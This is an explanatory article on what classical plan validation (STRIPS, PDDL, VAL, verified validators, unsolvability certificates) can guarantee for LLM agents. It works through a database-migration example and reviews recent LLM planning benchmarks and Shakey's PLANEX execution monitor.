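# Checking plans in advance and replanning during execution: what classical planning guarantees for LLM agents in software

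## What classical planning certifies and the assumptions it needs

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that works out which actions, in which order, lead from a given situation to a desired one. *Introduction to AI Planning* (Aiello and Georgievski, 2024) traces the field to 1966, when researchers wanted to give a wheeled robot some autonomy. The Stanford Research Institute developed the STRIPS planner for that robot, Shakey, in 1971, and the STRIPS way of describing actions is still standard. Classical planning, the most restricted form of planning, assumes that the planner knows the starting state completely, that every action has one immediate outcome, and that only the planner's own actions change anything. Under these assumptions, a program can prove before execution that a sequence of actions reaches its goal.

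LLM agents are programs in which a large language model chooses commands, runs them and reads the results. They work in shells, cloud accounts, databases and web services, where the starting state is partly unknown, commands sometimes fail halfway, and other people are working in the same system. Most agents revise their plans as they go. Whether checking a plan in advance helps them depends on what the check proves and which of its assumptions hold in these systems.

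### Planning tasks and valid plans

A planning task combines a domain model with an initial state and a goal. The domain model describes which actions exist, when each can be done and what each changes. Nau (2025), in *Deterministic Representation and Acting*, gives the usual formal version, which has five ingredients:

- S, a finite set of states;
- A, a finite set of actions;
- γ, a partial function that takes a state s and an action a to the next state γ(s, a);
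- s₀, the initial state;
- S_g, the set of goal states.

"Partial" means that γ(s, a) is undefined for some pairs, those in which action a is impossible in state s. When γ(s, a) is defined, a is applicable in s.

A plan is a sequence of actions a₁, …, aₙ. It is valid if each action aᵢ is applicable in state sᵢ₋₁, giving the next state sᵢ = γ(sᵢ₋₁, aᵢ), and the last state sₙ belongs to S_g.

For a very small system one could store γ as a lookup table. Anything larger needs a more compact description, and STRIPS supplies it with facts. A state is the set of facts that are true in it, and every fact outside the set counts as false. Each action has preconditions, which must hold for the action to be possible, and effects, which are the facts it makes true, add(a), and the facts it makes false, del(a). If the preconditions hold in s, then

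γ(s, a) = (s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a).

Applying an action first removes the facts it makes false, then adds the facts it makes true, and leaves the rest unchanged. The order matters only when an action deletes and adds the same fact. Under the formula above, that fact ends up true. Aiello and Georgievski add before deleting, so it ends up false. A planner and the program that checks its plans therefore have to use the same convention.

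Modellers usually write actions as schemas with parameters, such as copy(source, target), and let software fill in the objects. These schemas are commonly written in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. According to the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), several methods for verifying LLM agents build on such formalisms, of which PDDL is the most widely adopted.

### An example: moving a database

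Suppose an agent has to move a shop's database from an old server to a new one and clear the old server afterwards. Five facts are enough to model the job:

- *old-data*: the old server holds its records;
- *backup*: the backup holds every record ever written to the old server;
- *new-copy*: the new server holds every record ever written to the old server;
- *service-old*: the shop's website reads from and writes to the old server;
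- *service-new*: the website reads from and writes to the new server.

The agent has four actions.

| Action | Preconditions | Makes true | Makes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| back-up | old-data | backup | |
| copy | old-data | new-copy | |
| switch | new-copy, service-old | service-new | service-old |
| delete-old | backup, new-copy, service-new | | old-data |

At the start *old-data* and *service-old* are true and everything else is false. The goal is that *service-new* and *new-copy* are true and *old-data* is false. The plan is to back up, copy, switch and delete, and the model passes through these states:

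| State | Facts that are true |
|---|---|
| s₀, start | old-data, service-old |
| s₁, after back-up | old-data, service-old, backup |
| s₂, after copy | old-data, service-old, backup, new-copy |
| s₃, after switch | old-data, service-new, backup, new-copy |
| s₄, after delete-old | service-new, backup, new-copy |

The last row satisfies the goal, and each action's preconditions appear in the row above it. The plan is valid.

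### The validation procedure and its proof

A plan validator is a program that does this bookkeeping. The best known is VAL, which checked the entrants' plans at the third International Planning Competition. A validator needs an agreed meaning of "valid plan", and *The Automatic Validation Tool for PDDL2.1* (Howey and Long, 2003) explains that the exact semantics of the competition's input language provided one. For the STRIPS part of the language, the procedure is as follows.

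1. Take s₀ as the current state.
2. Read the next action of the plan and look it up in the domain model. If the model has no such action, or the arguments are of the wrong type, reject the plan.
3. Compare the action's preconditions with the current state. If one of them fails, reject the plan and report the step and the condition.
4. Otherwise remove from the current state what the action makes false and add what it makes true. Return to step 2 while any actions remain.
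5. After the last action, accept the plan if the current state satisfies the goal, and reject it if not.

If the agent had proposed backing up and then switching immediately, the validator would have stopped at the second action because *new-copy* is missing from s₁.

Induction on the number of actions proves that an accepted plan reaches the goal in the model. The claim is that after the validator accepts i actions, its current state is sᵢ, the state that a₁, …, aᵢ lead to from s₀. This is true for i = 0 because the validator starts in s₀. Suppose it is true for i and the validator accepts the next action. Step 3 has found that action's preconditions true in sᵢ, so γ(sᵢ, aᵢ₊₁) is defined, and step 4 computes it by the formula for γ. The current state is then sᵢ₊₁, so the claim holds for i + 1. After all n actions the current state is sₙ, and since the plan was accepted, step 5 found that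 sₙ satisfies the goal. Conversely, every valid plan is accepted, because the validator rejects a plan only where some part of the definition fails.

A plan that passes the check is valid whether a planner, an engineer or a language model wrote it, and even if the author's reasoning was poor.

The remaining assumption is that the validator itself is correct. The validation procedure is short, but real validators contain optimised code, and Abdulaziz and Lammich (2018), in *A Formally Verified Validator for Classical Planning Problems and Solutions*, found that VAL accepted some wrong plans. It confused facts whose argument names formed the same string when joined, so P(O, AOB) could satisfy the precondition P(OA, OB). The competition benchmarks had not exposed the error. Abdulaziz and Lammich built their own validator, with a proof checked by the theorem prover Isabelle that its core accepts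 a plan if and only if the task is well-formed and the plan is valid. The proof does not cover the parser, so a misread input file could still cause a wrong verdict. *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs* (2026) takes a similar approach with Lean, another theorem prover. It translates the PDDL task into Lean and proves that any plan that passes the check there also solves the original task.

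### The eight assumptions

The guarantee described so far applies to the model. *Introduction* (Nau, 2004), the opening slides for an earlier planning textbook, lists eight restrictions that together make a planning problem classical. Ordinary software violates each restriction in some cases.

| Assumption | What it means | What it excludes in software |
|---|---|---|
| Finite states | The system has a fixed, finite set of possible states | Commands that create objects the model has no name for yet, such as a fresh ticket number or server address |
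| Full observability | The agent always knows which state the system is in | Files it has not read, permissions it cannot see, a dashboard that shows old data |
| Determinism | An action has one possible outcome in each state | A request that times out and may or may not have gone through |
| No outside events | Only the plan's actions change the state | Customers, colleagues, scheduled jobs, automatic scaling |
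| Goals on final states | Success depends only on where the plan ends | "The site stays up throughout", "no password ever appears in a log" |
| Sequential plans | A plan is one fixed list of actions | Branches for the case that the copy fails, retry loops, parallel commands |
| No durations | Every action is instantaneous | A copy that runs for three hours, an access token that expires meanwhile |
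| Offline planning | The planner finishes before execution and hears nothing about it | An agent that reads each command's output before it chooses the next |

These restrictions depend on one another. Full observability, for instance, adds little if the others hold. A planner that knows the initial state s₀ can calculate every later state without observing it, provided each action has only one outcome and nobody else interferes. According to Nau's slides, dropping observability alone leaves only s₀ uncertain. For a software agent, observation in the middle of a task is therefore valuable because actions have uncertain outcomes and outside changes occur.

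Unlike the other assumptions, the offline restriction describes how the planner works rather than the system, so an agent can choose to drop it. Online planning means choosing actions while observing the results of earlier ones, and replanning means making a new plan from the current state after the old one fails or comes into doubt. Both still need some model of what actions do.

In his 2025 slides, Nau grants that most real environments violate the assumptions and that the predictions will contain errors, but he considers this acceptable as long as the errors are infrequent and do no severe harm. That rule is reasonable for a delivery robot that can try a door again, but it is less reassuring when a plan ends in a deletion.

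### A valid plan that loses an order

In the database example, the agent finishes the copy at 14:00. At 14:02 a customer places an order, and the website writes it to the old server because the service has not switched yet. The agent switches the service to the new server at 14:05 and deletes the old data at 14:10. This deletes the only record of the order, because the copy was finished before the order arrived and the backup is even older.

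The validator was correct, and each of the four commands worked as described. The customer broke the assumption that nothing happens except the plan's actions. In the model, *new-copy* is true from s₂ onward because no action makes it false, but in the real system both *new-copy* and *backup* became false at 14:02. The deletion then led to what planners call a dead end, a state from which the goal can't be reached, because no action in the model can recover the order.

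Rewording the facts would not fix the problem. If *new-copy* meant only "the new server holds the data as it stood when the copy finished", the late order would make nothing false, and the plan would reach its goal in the real system as well as in the model. But the order would still be lost. The problem would have moved from the list of assumptions to the goal, which would no longer express what the shop's owner wants.

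The sequence of the steps also matters in a way the model cannot express. The backup can come first, between the copy and the switch, or between the switch and the deletion. All three plans are valid and have four actions, so a validator has no basis for preferring one. If the backup comes after the switch, however, it would include the late order, because the old server no longer receives writes by then. The new server would still lack the order, but an engineer could restore it from the backup.

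### When the result carries over to the real system

Vladimir Lifschitz proved in 1987 that a STRIPS plan works outside its model under certain conditions. Abdulaziz and Lammich reproduced the theorem in Isabelle, and the proof file *Theory Lifschitz_Consistency* states these conditions precisely. It represents each real action as a partial function on real states. An action's description is sound if the action runs in every real state that satisfies the preconditions, and afterwards the facts it should make true are true, the facts it should make false are false, and all other facts keep their values. If the initial description is true and every action in the plan has a sound description, then the plan runs to its end and the predicted final state is true of the real one. The proof is again by induction over the plan.

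The theorem has no explicit premise about outside events because the formalism cannot represent them. It composes the real actions as functions, each applied directly to the result of the one before, so there is no step between two actions at which the customer's order could arrive.

A single plan needs less than Lifschitz's premises. Only the facts that the rest of the plan relies on at each point matter, and we can find them by working backwards from the goal. At the end, the plan relies on the goal itself. Before each action, it relies on that action's preconditions and on any facts it needs later that the action does not bring about. In the example, the plan relies on *old-data* and *service-old* at the start, and on *new-copy*, *backup* and *service-old* between copy and switch. The order at 14:02 made two of the last three false.

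A valid plan then reaches its goal in the real system if three conditions hold:

1. At the start, the facts the plan relies on are true.
2. During execution, nothing other than the plan's own actions changes a fact that the rest of the plan relies on.
3. Each action, in the real state in which its turn comes, runs to completion and leaves the facts that the rest of the plan relies on as the model predicts.

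The earlier induction works with small changes. After i actions, every fact the rest of the plan relies on is true in the real system, and after all n actions, those facts are the goal. The conditions are sufficient but slightly stronger than necessary, since a plan can also succeed by luck, for instance if a colleague copies the late order across by hand.

A plan can work even if the model is wrong about states the plan never visits or actions it never uses. In the example, the five facts allow 32 states, and the plan visits five of them. If the model is wrong about what *copy* does when the new server's disk is full, the plan still works as long as the disk has space. Experiments in *Tycho* (Lehmann, Aioanei and Vahdati, 2026) suggest that a more accurate model does not always make an agent more successful. The agent learns the rules of unfamiliar puzzle games by writing them down as a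 program. On 25 games, repairing the program automatically after wrong predictions produced much more accurate models than letting the playing agent choose when to request repairs. But the variant with automatic repair scored lower on a measure that rewards efficient play, 83.07 against 88.49. Each variant had only one run, so the size of the gap should not carry much weight.

A plan can succeed even if the model is wrong about states the plan never reaches, but a new plan may pass through those states and fail. Even a hundred successful runs of one plan therefore give little evidence that the model is correct about states outside that plan's route.

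Inspecting the model cannot show whether the three conditions hold, because they compare the model with something outside it, but an engineer can sometimes make them hold. If the agent stops all writes to the old server before the backup and keeps them stopped until the switch, no order can arrive in the gap, so the second condition holds as far as customers are concerned. The drawback is that the shop cannot take orders for some minutes. Conditions on outcomes are harder to enforce, and they are more likely to fail when the model leaves out detail. The single fact *old-data*, for example, stands for perhaps millions of records. *Metaphysics of Planning Domain Descriptions* shows that simple ways of abstracting a solvable real problem can yield a STRIPS-like model whose plans are incorrect in the real world, or one in which no plan exists. Whoever writes the model, whether an engineer, a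 language model or a program that learns from recorded runs, has to get the abstraction right on the states that matter.

### What validity leaves open

A valid plan need not be a good one. If the agent makes the backup twice, the plan has five actions instead of four but is still valid. Nau's 2025 slides define three stronger properties. A plan is minimal if removing one or more of its actions never leaves a solution, shortest if no solution has fewer actions, and optimal if no solution has a lower cost. The four-step plan is shortest because the goal requires the deletion, and the deletion requires the other three actions. That argument covers every possible plan. A validator checks only the plan it is given, so it can certify that the plan is valid but not that it is optimal.

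A validator's rejection also applies only to the plan it checked, and the task may still have a solution that nobody has proposed. A planner is complete if it finds a plan whenever one exists, and sound if every plan it returns is valid. Aiello and Georgievski describe a simple forward search from s₀ that is both. Showing that no plan exists takes a different kind of evidence. *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems* (2025) presents a checker for such evidence in the harder setting where actions have durations. In its comparison of earlier formal proof projects, a verified validator of classical PDDL plans took about 3,000 lines and a verified planner about 17,500, which gives some idea of the difference in effort.

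A validator compares the final state only with the written goal, which may leave out things people want. The goal in the database example does not mention the backup. If the agent had a fifth action, *drop-backup*, which frees storage and makes *backup* false, it could append this action to the plan. The validator would still accept the plan, because the backup was only a precondition for the deletion, though most shop owners would object. With an LLM agent, the gap between the written goal and what people want can be wide, because the user states the task in a sentence or two of ordinary language and a person or model has to turn that into facts.

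### The cost of checking and the cost of finding

Checking a plan takes little computation. For each action, the validator looks up a few preconditions and changes a few facts, so the work grows roughly in proportion to the length of the plan. Abdulaziz and Lammich ran their verified validator on plans from 27 competition domains. In 25 of them, no plan took longer than 0.35 seconds to check, and the slowest check overall took about five seconds.

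Finding a plan is generally harder than checking one. Bylander (1994), in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, proved that deciding whether a task has any valid plan is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that can be solved using memory polynomial in the size of the input, with no limit on time, and the PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in the class. They are at least as hard as the NP-complete problems, and computer scientists generally expect them to be harder. The result holds even if no action has more than two preconditions and two effects, about the size of the actions in the database example.

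The memory bound comes from a recursive search. To check whether at most N actions lead from state S to state T, the program tries every state M as a midpoint and checks whether S leads to M, and M to T, in half as many actions each. With k facts there are 2ᵏ states, so no plan needs more than 2ᵏ steps, and the halving goes about k levels deep. The program stores only a few states per level, though it may take an extremely long time. Bylander also translates any computation with limited memory into a planning task, using facts for the memory's contents and actions for the machine's transitions. A plan exists exactly when the computation succeeds, so a fast general planner could solve every problem in PSPACE quickly.

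Planning is hard largely because actions can undo things. If actions can only make facts true, each useful step adds at least one new fact, so no plan needs more steps than there are facts. Planning is then NP-complete, and it becomes solvable in polynomial time if preconditions can't require a fact to be false. When actions can also make facts false, even the shortest plan can be exponentially long. For example, thirty facts can serve as the digits of a binary counter, and a plan that counts from zero to the maximum takes more than a billion steps. Checking each step takes little computation, but a validator would have to check all of them.

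Deciding whether a plan exists is harder in the worst case when the input consists of action schemas, which are actions with parameters. The problem is then complete for EXPSPACE, the class that allows exponential memory, as Nau's 2025 slides report. If the domain model is fixed in advance, the problem is back in PSPACE. This is the case for an agent with a fixed set of tools, though it can still face a great many concrete actions. Aiello and Georgievski count 45 million ways to fill in one loading action with 250 trucks, 250 containers and 720 locations. Typical instances are often far easier than the worst case, and planners that estimate the distance to the goal solve many of them quickly.

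Because checking a plan takes less computation than finding one, an unreliable but inventive source could propose plans and a small program could check them. The checker should probably not be a language model. In *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans*, Sarrof, Du and colleagues (2026) studied whether a transformer, the kind of neural network behind such models, can learn from short plans to check long ones. They proved that it can for two classes of domain, those in which actions never make a fact false and those in which every effect of an action changes something. In the first class, a fact is true if it was true initially or some action has added it. In the second, it is enough to count how often actions have added and removed the fact. In STRIPS domains generally, the network may have to find the last action that changed a fact, and in some domains they do not expect transformers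 to learn to do this for plans of arbitrary length. The database example belongs to neither of the two classes, because the agent deletes data and may back up twice, but this does not prove that it is one of the hard domains. An ordinary program does not need to search for the last change, because it updates its list of facts after every action.

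## Language models as planners with an external plan validator

A language model can propose plans in a loop with a validator that checks them. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) proposed a general design of this kind, LLM-Modulo, in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*. In its simplest use, every classical assumption holds and only the planner is unreliable. The loop then runs as follows.

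1. The language model reads the planning task and proposes a complete plan.
2. The validator steps through the plan.
3. If the validator accepts the plan, the loop returns it and ends.
4. If not, a controller program turns the error message into a new prompt, and the language model proposes another plan.
5. After a fixed number of rounds without success, the loop gives up.

In the database example, the language model might first propose to back up, copy, delete the old data and then switch. The validator rejects this plan at the third action because *service-new* is false. It can't check the fourth action, since γ gives no state from which to continue. The error message identifies the deletion as the invalid action, and swapping the last two actions repairs the plan.

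Kambhampati and colleagues list four kinds of feedback: a bare rejection, one error, all errors, and a suggested repair. They also allow several checkers, which they call critics. A plan must pass every critic that tests correctness. Other critics judge matters such as style or a user's preferences. A language model can serve as one of these other critics, but its approval carries no guarantee.

### Sound but incomplete

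The loop returns a plan only after the validator accepts it, so every plan it returns is valid. This would be true even if the candidate plans were random sequences of actions instead of a language model's output.

This guarantee depends on the checker being a separate, reliable program. Kambhampati and colleagues describe an experiment in which GPT-4 had to colour the points of a graph so that no two connected points shared a colour. The model was no better at checking colourings than at producing them. When it criticised its own answers, the results got worse, because it rejected correct colourings and ended with wrong ones.

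The loop is sound but not complete. If each attempt independently produces a valid plan with probability p, the probability that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1% and 15 attempts, that is about 14%. If the language model never produces the kind of plan that the task needs, p is zero and more attempts don't help. Feedback can raise p, and so can prompts that steer the model towards a different kind of plan. But if the loop ends without a valid plan, the user learns only that these attempts failed. Users who need completeness can run a complete classical planner after the last round, though its search may take exponentially long.

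Kambhampati and colleagues acknowledge that a classical planner can be orders of magnitude more efficient than the loop on problems it can handle. They see the loop's advantage in problems that are awkward to express in a planning language, where the critics can be ordinary code. On a travel-planning benchmark, the best earlier methods using GPT-3.5 Turbo solved 0.7% of the tasks. A loop with critics for budgets and similar constraints solved about six times as many within ten rounds, but most tasks remained unsolved.

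### From PlanBench to competition tasks

The claim in the 2024 title that language models "can't plan" is based largely on PlanBench, a 2023 benchmark. Its best-known tasks come from Blocksworld, a domain in which a hand rearranges stacks of blocks one block at a time. Given one worked example, GPT-4 solved 206 of 600 Blocksworld tasks. When misleading words replaced the names of the actions and facts, it solved 26. Renaming makes no difference to a classical planner, so Kambhampati and colleagues concluded that language models retrieve approximate plans from their training data. With up to 15 rounds of feedback from VAL, GPT-4 solved 82% of tasks in Blocksworld and 70% in a logistics domain, but only about 10% in the renamed Blocksworld.

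Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2026) tested newer models on much harder tasks in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*. They generated 360 new tasks, 45 in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, to reduce the risk that a model had seen them in training. The new Blocksworld tasks have up to 477 blocks, and some of their plans run to more than 1,000 steps, whereas PlanBench's have at most five blocks and need at most 16 steps. Each language model received the PDDL files, two examples with plans from other domains, and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt per task and no tools, and VAL checked the result. Three classical planners had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory for each task.

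Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 tasks. The best classical planner, Scorpion Maidu, which won one track of the 2023 competition, solved 234. GPT-5 solved 205, about as many as LAMA, a common baseline planner, which solved 204. Two older GPT models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.1, solved 0 and 20 tasks respectively.

| Domain (45 tasks each) | Scorpion Maidu | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, names replaced | GPT-5 | GPT-5, names replaced |
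|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld: restack blocks | 29 | 34 | 31 | 21 | 12 |
| Childsnack: serve sandwiches, some children have allergies | 23 | 44 | 40 | 38 | 33 |
| Floortile: robots paint a pattern on a floor | 21 | 25 | 18 | 10 | 3 |
| Miconic: a lift carries passengers | 45 | 36 | 35 | 35 | 28 |
| Rovers: planetary vehicles collect samples | 31 | 16 | 15 | 14 | 10 |
| Sokoban: push boxes to target squares | 22 | 15 | 14 | 15 | 7 |
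| Spanner: collect spanners and tighten nuts | 30 | 45 | 44 | 45 | 38 |
| Transport: deliver packages by vehicle | 33 | 30 | 34 | 27 | 21 |
| All 360 tasks | 234 | 245 | 231 | 205 | 152 |

Gemini solved 11 more tasks than Scorpion Maidu overall, but the gap between them varied widely by domain, with Gemini ahead in four domains and behind in the other four. The language models did especially well where the same pattern of actions repeats, as in Childsnack and Spanner. Since VAL can check plans from any source, a user could run both Gemini and Scorpion Maidu and keep whichever plan passes. This would solve at least 279 tasks, the total from using only the better of the two in each domain.

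The columns headed "names replaced" show results after Corrêa and colleagues replaced the names of all actions, facts and objects with random strings. If a language model merely recalled plans by their wording, its score should fall sharply. GPT-4.1 did drop from 20 tasks to none, and GPT-5 lost about a quarter of its total, but Gemini 3.1 Pro lost less than 6%. Gemini might still have recognised familiar puzzles from their structure. Its reasoning text shows that it regularly did so in Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport, and never in the other four domains. Yet its total fell by seven tasks in each group of domains, so recognition probably explains little of the result.

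Weaker models depend more on names. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, 2026) reports that the older model Qwen 2.5-72B's share of valid plans fell from 67.5% to 40.0% as more of the names in the same 40 small Blocksworld tasks were replaced. The model never declined to answer, but more of its plans contained malformed or impossible actions, which a validator catches.

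Several valid plans in the experiment by Corrêa and colleagues have more than 200 steps, and GPT-5 found one with 1,729 steps for the lift domain. If each step independently had a 0.1% chance of being wrong, a plan of that length would be valid less than one time in five. Lift plans are repetitive, however, because serving the passengers one after another is enough.

These results took far more computation than a classical search. The classical planners ran on a single processor core and typically needed seconds for the tasks they solved. DeepSeek-R1, which solved 157 tasks, needs more than 1,000 GiB of GPU memory to run. Corrêa and colleagues say the language models use orders of magnitude more energy and time. They also tested only whether a model finds any valid plan. Classical planners keep a clear advantage at finding shortest plans.

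The 2024 claim that language models can't plan is therefore out of date for the strongest models, but the reasons for using an external validator still hold. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on 115 of the 360 tasks, and without VAL a user would have had no reliable way to tell its valid plans from faulty ones. In this experiment, VAL checked the plans but gave the models no feedback, so the scores correspond to a single round of the LLM-Modulo loop. More rounds could have increased the number of solved tasks but not reduced it.

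### Stepping through a simulator

A language model can try out one action at a time instead of submitting a whole plan. *Agentic LLM Planning via Step-Wise PDDL Simulation* (Göbel, Lorang and colleagues, 2026) describes a PDDL simulator that a language model operates through tool calls. After each action, the simulator returns whether the action was possible, the new state, and whether the goal holds. The model can also request a list of currently possible actions or go back to the start.

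Göbel and colleagues compared stepping through the simulator with direct generation on 102 Blocksworld tasks, using the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 for both. In direct generation, the model wrote complete plans until one passed validation, starting over after each failure without being told what was wrong. Both methods had 180 seconds per task. Stepping through the simulator solved 68 tasks (66.7%), direct generation 65 (63.7%), and the classical planner Fast Downward 87 (85.3%). Stepping used 5.7 times as many tokens per solved task as direct generation. Each method ran only once per task, so the three-task difference between stepping and direct generation may be due to chance.

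Göbel and colleagues attribute the small gain to the kind of feedback. The simulator confirms that an action was possible but doesn't show whether it brought the goal closer. The language model has to judge its own progress, and sometimes does so badly. On six tasks it stopped early and declared the task unsolvable, although direct generation found valid plans for four of them. A programming agent, by contrast, sees failing tests and compiler messages that point to specific faults.

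This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it. Göbel and colleagues suggest a direct test that would add an estimate of the remaining distance to the goal after each step. The time limit may also have hurt the stepping method, because every action takes a separate call. A more basic reason to expect little from a simulator here is that in a classical task every later state already follows from the PDDL files, so the simulator only takes over the work of tracking states. An agent in a real system can learn something new from each result, but it may have no way to reset after a fatal mistake.

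### Who checks the checker

A loop that keeps proposing plans until one passes needs a more reliable validator than a planning competition does. If a validator wrongly accepts one faulty plan in a thousand, the chance that it accepts at least one of 15 faulty proposals is about 1.5%. Kambhampati and colleagues also suggest training language models on the plans that the loop accepts. Any faulty plan that the validator accepted would then enter the training data, and its faults could become more common in later proposals.

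VAL is a C++ program with many optimisations for speed. It confused facts with similar names, and Abdulaziz and Lammich found that it also sometimes rejected valid plans containing an action without preconditions and crashed on 111 competition instances. They also tested INVAL, a validator written in Common Lisp to stay close to the definition of PDDL. It was much slower than VAL and could run forever on domains with circular types.

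Abdulaziz and Lammich's validator separates the definition of a valid plan from the program that checks it. The definition takes 50 lines in Isabelle, while the corresponding part of VAL takes 224 lines of code. The definition is short enough for people to read and criticise, and an Isabelle proof shows that the fast program follows it. *AI Planning Languages Semantics* (Abdulaziz and Lammich, 2020) contains the definitions and proofs, which also cover the input language of Fast Downward. Users still have to trust the unverified parser, Isabelle and the definition itself.

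*Formal Semantics and Formally Verified Validation for Temporal Planning* (Abdulaziz and Koller, 2022) extended the method to actions with durations, such as a copy that runs for three hours. It represents each action by an instantaneous start, an instantaneous end, and a condition that must hold in between. For such plans, VAL requires the user to set a minimum time gap between actions, and it rejects some valid plans if the gap is too large. The verified validator calculates with exact fractions and needs no such setting. In tests on competition domains, the two programs gave the same verdict on every plan. The verified one was slower but never took more than a second.

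### Certificates that no plan exists

No validator checked the six verdicts of "unsolvable" in the simulator experiment, because a validator needs a plan to check. Specialised planners also make mistakes about whether a plan exists. *Formally Verified SAT-Based AI Planning* (2020) reports that the planner Madagascar sometimes wrongly ruled out any plan of a given length.

A claim that no plan exists can come with evidence of its own. Nicodemus (2026), in *Formalizing Unsolvability Certificates for Automated Planning in Lean 4*, sets out a method by Eriksson, Röger and Helmert. In its simplest form, the certificate is a set of states with three properties:

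- the initial state belongs to the set;
- no goal state belongs to it;
- every action that is possible in a state of the set leads to a state that is also in the set.

By induction on the number of actions, every state a plan can reach lies in the set, so no plan reaches the goal. Conversely, every unsolvable task has such a certificate, because the set of all reachable states is one.

Suppose the agent in the database example has no *copy* action. The certificate is then the set of all states in which *new-copy* is false. This set contains the initial state but no goal state, because the goal requires *new-copy*. None of the three remaining actions makes *new-copy* true. The set contains 16 of the 32 possible states, but a checker does not need to check each one, because the short description "*new-copy* is false" covers them all.

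Many tasks have no certificate this short. *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems* explains that certificates can be exponentially long in the worst case unless NP equals PSPACE. Proving a task unsolvable is PSPACE-complete, so if every unsolvable task had a certificate of polynomial length that a program could check in polynomial time, all of PSPACE would lie within NP. Researchers have extended Fast Downward to write certificates, but the method doesn't require them to come from a planner. A language model could propose "*new-copy* stays false", and a checker would test the claim against each action.

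The checkers for these certificates can also have bugs. While writing a verified checker, which is still unfinished, Nicodemus found a serious bug in Helve, an existing C++ checker. One of Helve's rules should check that one set of actions is contained in another. Because of a wrong variable name, Helve compared the second set with itself, so the check always passed. A certificate could therefore include the false statement that the set of all actions is contained in the empty set. The set containing only the initial state is closed under the empty set of actions, because there are no actions that could lead out of it. The false statement then implies that it is closed under all actions, so the task counts as unsolvable if the initial state is not a goal state. Helve rejects this exact derivation for another reason, but Nicodemus shows that a modified version can work for particular tasks.

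### Strong planning and a wrong domain model

Kambhampati and colleagues describe a plan that has passed VAL as "guaranteed correct by its model", and a certificate is likewise correct only relative to the model. If the model lacks the *copy* action only because someone forgot to include it, the certificate above is correct, but an engineer could copy the data by hand.

Planning scores have this limit too. Corrêa and colleagues gave every language model the correct PDDL files, and Göbel and colleagues explicitly took the domain model and the initial state as given. Their results show how well a language model plans with rules it can read, but not whether it would notice that a rule is wrong. A language model with a perfect score on all 360 tasks could still lose the late order in the database example, because the plan that loses it is valid.

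Better planning can make an error in the domain model more harmful. Suppose the model omits *backup* as a precondition of *delete-old*. The original four-action plan is still valid, but so is one that only copies, switches and deletes. A planner that looks for short plans will choose the shorter one and skip the backup, while a less capable planner that imitates the usual procedure might keep it.

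A language model may have an advantage over a classical planner here because it can use the meaning of action names. It may associate *delete-old* with backups and add a backup step that the domain model does not require, whereas a classical planner treats the name as an arbitrary label. The same associations can mislead the language model when a tool does not do what its name suggests. The experiments with replaced names do not show which effect is stronger, because the domain model was correct in all of them. The validator enforces only the preconditions that someone has written down, whichever planner is used.

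The scores are still encouraging for an agent with an accurate domain model, because the strongest language models can often find long plans and a validator filters out the invalid ones. Most of the remaining risk then lies in the domain model. In the LLM-Modulo design, a language model may help draft the domain model, and human experts correct the draft once per domain. The experts don't have to review every plan, but a mistake they miss affects every later plan that relies on it.

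## Shakey's execution monitor: rechecking a plan against the observed state

Even if the domain model is right, the state can change while an agent is working. The robot Shakey faced this problem in the early 1970s. It was a battery-powered vehicle with a television camera, touch sensors and a bar for pushing boxes. It worked in seven rooms joined by eight doors, where a door might be closed or a box might block the way. The STRIPS planner planned a sequence of actions, and a second program, PLANEX, carried it out. PLANEX was an early execution monitor, a component that compares the observed state with what the rest of the plan requires.

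In *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972) wrote that many execution problems would disappear if the system made a new plan after every action, but they rejected this as too slow. On four test problems, STRIPS took three to 14 minutes to produce plans of four to seven actions without reusing stored plans. They therefore designed PLANEX to drop steps that had become unnecessary, repeat steps that had failed, and call STRIPS only when neither was enough.

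### Kernels and the triangle table

Before each action, PLANEX needs the set of facts that the rest of the plan relies on. Fikes (1971), in *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS*, calls this set a kernel and computes it backwards from the goal. For a plan a₁, …, aₙ, the last kernel Kₙ₊₁ contains the facts that the goal requires. Each earlier kernel is

Kᵢ = pre(aᵢ) ∪ (Kᵢ₊₁ \ add(aᵢ)).

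This is the earlier rule for finding the facts that a plan relies on, written as a formula. The formula works only if aᵢ makes nothing in Kᵢ₊₁ false, which is always true of a valid plan. Planning researchers now call this step goal regression. The blog post *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, named after the 1972 paper, describes how a recent planner, Moose, uses goal regression to learn general rules from example plans.

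In the database example, the goal also requires *old-data* to be false. We can treat this as one more fact, which the deletion supplies. Working backwards then gives five kernels:

| Kernel | What must hold | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | service-new, new-copy, old-data false | The goal itself |
| delete-old | backup, new-copy, service-new | The deletion makes old-data false and needs these three facts |
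| switch | new-copy, service-old, backup | The switch supplies service-new and needs new-copy and service-old |
| copy | old-data, service-old, backup | The copy supplies new-copy and needs old-data |
| back-up | old-data, service-old | The backup supplies backup and needs old-data |

Many facts appear in several kernels, and in Shakey's system testing a fact could require a theorem-prover search. PLANEX therefore stored all the kernels in one triangle table. Each row shows the facts an action requires, and the columns show where those facts come from.

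| Needed by | Start | back-up | copy | switch | delete-old |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| back-up | old-data | | | | |
| copy | old-data | | | | |
| switch | service-old | | new-copy | | |
| delete-old | | backup | new-copy | service-new | |
| Goal | | | new-copy | service-new | old-data false |

An action's kernel consists of the entries in its row and all rows below it that are in columns to the left of the action's own column. For *switch*, these are *service-old*, *backup* and *new-copy*.

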